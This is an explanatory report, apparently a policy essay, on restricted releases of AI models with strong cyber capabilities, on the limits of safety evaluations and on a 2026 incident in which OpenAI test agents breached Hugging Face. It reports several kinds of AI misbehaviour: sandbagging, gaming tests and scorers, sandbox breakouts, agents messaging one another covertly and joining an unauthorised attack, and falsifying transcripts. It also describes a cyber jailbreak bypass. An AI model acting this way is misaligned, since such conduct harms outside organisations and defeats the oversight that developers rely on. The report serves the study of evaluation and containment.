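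Neither network had active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

### The limited release

Anthropic had already announced the restriction when AISI published its results. It based this decision on its own finding, described in *Project Glasswing*, that the model had identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic attributed this skill to the model's general ability to understand and change code. Without any tests, the company would probably have sold Mythos Preview as another coding model and learned about the danger from its customers. AISI's independent check of the claim was useful because a company has commercial reasons to describe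 its product as exceptionally powerful.

After the discovery, Anthropic could have added classifiers and released the model widely, as it had when it could not rule out help with biological weapons. But it said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent such a model from being misused and possibly causing severe harm. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not list cyberattacks by customers as a covered risk, so no threshold in that policy required Anthropic to restrict the release. If it had released the model widely, any paying customer could probably have used it in April, with safeguards the company considered inadequate.

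Restricting the release also cost Anthropic far less than a pause would have. It could keep improving the model and charge its partners for access after they used up to $100 million in free credits. That may help explain why it held back a product so soon after ruling out promising to stop training.

Anthropic gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

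Repairs were slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, and it classified 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they customarily have before a flaw is made public, and some patches probably went uncounted. But Anthropic also acknowledged that too few people were available to do the work, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

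In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures. He also disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. After five months, the security company VulnCheck could not reconcile Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes with Anthropic's public lists. Part of the discrepancy could be flaws that maintainers patched without announcing it, but outsiders cannot check unlisted fixes.

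More people to write and install patches might have helped defenders more than a stronger model. In three weeks, businesses used Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this went faster largely because the businesses were fixing their own code.

### Access through a contractor

The restriction worked only if Anthropic could keep unapproved users out. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors.

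Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents, and saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems and had no sign that its own systems were affected. It does not appear to have published the outcome, so the users' identities, how long they had access and what they did with it remain unconfirmed. The claim that they did not use the model for hacking comes from the same unnamed person.

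Nobody reported that the group had copied the model's weights, and Anthropic could cut off access through the vendor once it knew. But if the account is right, the restriction failed on its first day against people who had little more than a colleague's login. A criminal group or an intelligence service could have used the same login and would have had no reason to reveal it to a journalist. Outside testing adds to the risk of unauthorized access because every contractor who evaluates a model needs some access to it.

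Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a misconfigured publishing system had already exposed a draft announcement of the model about two weeks before the launch. No known harm came from either lapse. Better security would probably have made little visible difference to the public in this case, but the release was less restricted in practice than Anthropic had intended.

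### The June export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A few Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before the launch. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. The US government, AISI and others together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

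Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the bypass was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

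The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

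Applying these powers to Anthropic was new in several ways. An earlier export rule had covered model weights, whereas this order appeared to control the model itself. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. Nobody had used the rule about military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

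Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order did very little to reduce the risk from this bypass, since the other models stayed available. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* questioned why the government had singled out Anthropic. It noted speculation that the government had targeted the company deliberately, because the Department of War had named it a supply chain risk in February.

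On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and the news site CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

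Without the order, Anthropic would probably still have fixed the bypass, perhaps less quickly, and its partners would not have lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. The government did gain from the dispute, as Anthropic promised it expanded early access to powerful models and their safeguards, and technical staff to work with government evaluators. Anthropic said this continued existing work, so the order may have brought forward commitments the company would have made anyway.

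A common standard might have prevented the dispute, because developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easy the technique is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on added ability. The government might not have accepted that score, but both sides would have known what they disagreed about.

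### How much time the restriction bought

A restricted release stops protecting people once anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that two leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

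AISI's main example was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on tasks that test individual skills. It got as far in The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again, so such safeguards would hardly slow an attacker.

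Four to seven months after 7 April is early August to early November 2026. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, because the closed models in its comparison came out before that jump in ability.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and later published the weights as planned. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the attack that had set Mythos apart, in 1 of 10 attempts, TechInformed reported. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, similarly found that closed models were more reliable over long operations.

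Some critics think the restriction achieved very little. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that freely available models are already extremely useful for attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. These tests are narrower than AISI's network attack, so both results could be correct. Mythos Preview may have given little extra help to an attacker looking for a single flaw, but it would have given much more to one who wanted a model to carry out a whole attack unaided.

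Competitors' closed models also limited what Anthropic could achieve by restricting Mythos Preview. AISI dates the jumps in ability of both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to April, and GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. By mid-June, Anthropic was describing GPT-5.5 as widely available. If OpenAI's safeguards were good enough to stop serious attackers, Anthropic's restriction probably gained around four months, and possibly as many as seven. It gained only weeks if attackers could get around those safeguards.

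Even four months is short compared with the time it takes to repair software. If maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw, one reported on 7 April should be patched by early July, leaving users a month to install the patch before the earliest date in the estimate. But on 22 May Anthropic had still not reported 827 confirmed serious flaws. Even if it had reported them all that day, maintainers would have had until 20 August to fix them, past that earliest date.

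## Three measurements that show what tests can and cannot establish

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because tests had revealed a dangerous ability. A developer has weaker evidence to act on when tests reveal no such ability, or when the model recognises a test or cheats on it. Three measurements from 2025 and 2026 illustrate these problems: a trial in a biology laboratory, a comparison of a safety test with real use, and an attempt to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete.

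### What an evaluation has to get right

An evaluation should start from a threat specific enough to test. "Help with biological weapons" is too vague, but "a person with no laboratory training produces a virus from its genetic sequence" can be tested because it specifies who acts, what they must do and what counts as success.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that testers assume a lot when they use other tasks to stand in for the threat. A model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on similar questions from that set, but the problems a real attacker faces aren't drawn from it.

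Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, can greatly change a test's result. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

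A score also means little unless we know how well people do without the model. If people with a search engine do as well as people with the model, the model adds little danger, however high it scores. A developer that sets its threshold in advance also needs a rule for handling uncertainty, because an estimate can fall below the threshold while its margin of error extends above it.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

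Written biology tests don't show whether a beginner could use a model's advice at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

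The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central ones: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

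Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Some evidence also suggested that AI helped people make partial progress. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

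The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

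The pooled estimate makes a benefit above 2.6-fold unlikely, so a developer could use these results to reject the claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into capable virologists. The results don't justify removing safeguards, because even a twofold benefit might matter when the possible harm is a pandemic.

We can infer even less from the results about later models. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they got the materials right about as often as the other group. A later model may not make those mistakes, and Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology system that already makes far fewer. Users may also get better at working with models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single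 model. But more use alone may not be enough, because people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The trial was easier than a real attack in other ways. Participants had an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials illicitly, and never had to combine their separate tasks into one process. Hong and colleagues advise against using their figures as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

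More recent biology tests cover newer models but lack this design. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* discusses the tests that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, in which teams used the model to plan research. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The estimates depend on the graders' judgement and can't show whether a novice would now succeed in the lab.

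### A safety test compared with real use

A model that recognises an evaluation might hide an ability or behave differently from how it would in normal use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw a model hide an ability in 2025. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note that threatened high-scoring models with deletion. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed.

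A single episode can't show how common such behaviour is or which way it usually pushes the results. A study published on 3 November 2026 by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen comes closer to showing this. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that they compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases of real use, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. The models' written reasoning included mentions of being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

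All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models behave well only when they think someone is checking. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that what the models thought the test was for mattered more. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning itself for a trick.

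The real cases only roughly matched the test cases, and six models are a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help a developer choose between two models, but it was a poor guide to how often either would ignore a warning in practice.

Developers' latest system cards, the reports they publish with new models, show that models' awareness of being tested is rising. Anthropic looked for unstated awareness with tools that read a model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that treating the situation as a test influenced a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether this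 made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

That gap makes other good results harder to interpret. Anthropic also tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Most of the problems could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 may be more restrained, or it may be better at recognizing the test. Opus 5.5 offers some evidence for restraint, because it broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios even though its awareness score was almost the same as Mythos 5.1's. But the same degree of awareness could affect two models differently.

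*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that changed only what the model believed, by adding a line to a programming task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice ran the experiment in a few days, reported the comparison for a single task and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, the newer model's good conduct depends much more than the older model's on whether it thinks it is being tested.

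The trend extends beyond Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from showing almost no evaluation awareness to showing nearly as much as American models.

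### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to count cheating

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate this length for each task and fit a logistic curve to the model's results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

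In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Estimates for the most capable models therefore depend on a small number of long tasks.

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

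| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **As failure, its usual rule** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Left out of the data** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **As success** | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The estimates differ so much partly because the curve for a highly capable model is very flat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for a 50% chance of success and about 70 minutes for an 80% chance, which makes *b* roughly 0.6. At that slope, raising the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 45% to 65% moves the time horizon from about 11 hours to about 45 hours. Marking a few long tasks differently can therefore multiply METR's estimate several times.

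METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, measures what the model achieves within the limits of the task. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model reaches the goal by any means. This is relevant to a model that might act against its developer, but it also gives credit for exploiting weaknesses specific to METR's tests. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

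These choices could lead a regulator to opposite conclusions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The model would need no special treatment on the first figure but would be far ahead of every other model on the second.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion, the most important one for safety, on evidence from outside the test. The long-term trend and OpenAI's results on other benchmarks suggested that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. OpenAI's legal and communications staff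 also had to approve METR's post. METR says this did not change any of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. But if a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and an ordinary test before release could not rule that out. peralice ran into a small version of this problem five months later, when Fable 5.2 seemed almost unbelievably honest until a closer look showed that it had made false claims about its own solutions.

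### Why a clean result proves little

Barnett and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were early to state the general criticism. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much, but testers can't conclude from a failure that the ability is missing, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they brought out everything the model can do. Better tools or further training might later enable it to succeed.

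Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle be enough to assess misuse, if evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators can gain that advantage by retraining the model, which an ordinary customer may be unable to do. Someone who steals the weights can retrain it too, so the advantage depends on keeping the weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about models that act on their own, since such a model might use its abilities better than any evaluator can.

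A null result is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to find the ability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model doubles a novice's odds of success. If a trial with a 36% chance of detecting this finds nothing, the developer should lower its estimate only to about 22%. If the trial had a 90% chance of detecting it, the estimate should fall to about 4%. Hong and colleagues could calculate the chance of detection for their trial. Nobody can calculate this for elicitation, which is why Barnett and Thiergart's argument is hard to answer.

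They also doubt that weaker warning signs will always appear before a dangerous ability does. Even if they do, the ability may follow before the next test, or the two may appear at once. METR has tried to address this by following trends. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with earlier progress. It considered the model a low-risk step partly because it saw no change in architecture or training incentives that would affect the risk. Relying on trends is reasonable while progress stays steady, but trends can change. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that a change of slope now fits its index of model ability better than the one-time jump it had reported before.

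The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has many authors, supports part of the criticism. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the report found that tests before release increasingly failed to reflect how systems behaved afterwards. This supports the view that testing has fallen behind, but it does not imply Barnett and Thiergart's stronger claim that better tests can't solve the problem.

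### Test results as an argument for release

At launch, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model and cited a new test of whether models go beyond their authorised target. Astra never did so, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. The difference may reflect a real improvement, but Mowshowitz describes Astra as highly aware of evaluations, even when it does not mention them, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the work is real.

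Ambiguous results give a developer even more freedom. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate from around the release of Mythos 5.2 that put the increase at 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28). When the analysts refitted their model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Anthropic said in the system card that it did not believe it had reached the threshold, but Mowshowitz argued that it could not rule this out. Anthropic has the stronger case if the rule uses the best estimate, but not if a developer must rule out the danger.

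The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Mowshowitz raises a similar objection to Anthropic's biology and hacking tests, saying he could not tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

Barnett and Thiergart warned of this pressure in 2024. They expected that once a test set off an alarm, companies would have strong reasons to find a quick fix or argue that the science was too immature to justify stopping. But Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview showed that test results do not always favour release.

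### Changes in design

Better design can answer some of these criticisms. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and halt development if the developers can't justify them. For the biology trial, one such assumption would be that success at separate tasks predicts success at the whole process. Stating this assumption would show outsiders what to challenge, though it could still be false.

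*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. Testers can use it to find which tests most need to be more realistic. OpenAI builds tests from real conversations and gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. This search can reveal rare failures that a fixed set of questions would miss, but finding none would not prove that none exist.

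| Criticism | Change that helps | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers may miss an ability** | Give outside testers the developer's own tools, the right to retrain the model, and versions without safety training | Nobody knows when elicitation is complete |
| **Written tests may overstate help to novices** | Run larger laboratory trials with a control group and record partial progress | Newer models appear before the results do |
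| **Models recognise tests** | Use realistic cases, compare results with real use, and vary what the model believes | Awareness that leaves no visible sign |
| **The scoring rule decides the result** | Choose the main rule in advance, publish the alternatives, and repair tasks that allow cheating | The right rule depends on the threat |
| **Developers interpret doubtful results in their own favour** | Fix thresholds and the treatment of uncertainty in advance, and let outsiders check | Someone must be able to enforce the decision |

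The changes can also conflict. Laboratory trials are realistic but slow, while automated tests are fast enough to run on every new model but easier for models to recognise as tests. A developer could run the automated tests each time and use occasional trials to check how well the tests predict human performance.

None of this yet deals with a model that recognises tests without showing it. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect. Barnett and Thiergart point out that retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities works only where people can supply examples of the skill, so it would not reveal a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

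## The Hugging Face attack and the training pauses that followed

Testing a model for a dangerous ability can cause harm if the model gets out of the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent here is a copy of a model that does a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice and cancelled the release of a new model, and Anthropic had suspended some of its work. Both companies had already weakened their pledges to pause, so the episode gives some evidence of what developers do when they haven't firmly promised to stop.

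### A test without the usual safeguards

OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The company uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. For the test, it switched off the classifiers that its public products use to block high-risk hacking, so that it could see the models' full capabilities. It relied on a sandbox without direct internet access to keep the agents away from real systems.

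This left containment as almost the only safeguard. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later experiment on how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. Restoring ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. Testers need strong elicitation to learn anything from a model's failure, but it also makes the test more dangerous.

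Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never intended to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, also with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Some were impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to use could not be exploited. The agents rarely gave up, and as they spent more effort on reasoning, some turned to riskier methods.

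### How 700 agents joined an attack

OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages in an internal service they shared. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

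The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to collect information for the rest. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone.

The models were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented a check on how answers were obtained, so the attack did not raise their scores.

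The attack did not require the agents to be hostile towards people. In their written reasoning, several recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assigned task. One noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but this didn't prevent the attack because hundreds of other agents carried on.

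The agents also researched how to alter their own transcripts, the records of what they had done. METR found small, successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This probably made little difference in July, but it would matter much more if a later model did it well, because investigators and automated monitors both depend on those records.

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing network settings, and the training reinforced this. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of training models to work in teams.

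METR's investigation had limits. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that its staff delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions. These limits give little reason to doubt the main figures, but they mean that the account of why OpenAI missed the warnings comes from OpenAI.

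### Warnings from May to July

By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission and were leaving notes for one another. An internal team noticed both around that time. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

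On 5 July, after a flood of agent activity knocked out an internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, removed the agents' access and blocked the route they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response had not understood the significance of the message board, and agents rebuilt it the next day.

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of the infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who worked from Hugging Face's published timeline. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according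 to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI to investigate its own research systems, where agents had again gained administrator access. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

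Hugging Face detected, stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. A victim with weaker monitoring might not have noticed the attack at all. OpenAI made the connection a week after Hugging Face cut the agents off, and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the agents behaving this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the technical report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

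OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. It doesn't show how well they would catch something unfamiliar. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who investigated one let the test continue.

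### Containment failed more than measurement did

Epoch AI, a research institute, argued that the failure was in containment and company practice, because tests had already shown that models could mount attacks like this. Results from earlier in the year support this. In April, AISI had watched both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. In June, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. OpenAI therefore had evidence that such models could break into networks and would break rules to pass a test.

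Those tests had not measured how agents behave in large numbers. AISI's network attack and METR's time horizon both concern a single model working alone. The July agents shared credentials and techniques, so each could start from what others had already done. A better test might have revealed this, but OpenAI could tell that something was wrong without one, because it had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet in May.

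Anthropic had this problem too. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. At that rate, if runs are independent, a developer that carries out 30 runs has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action.

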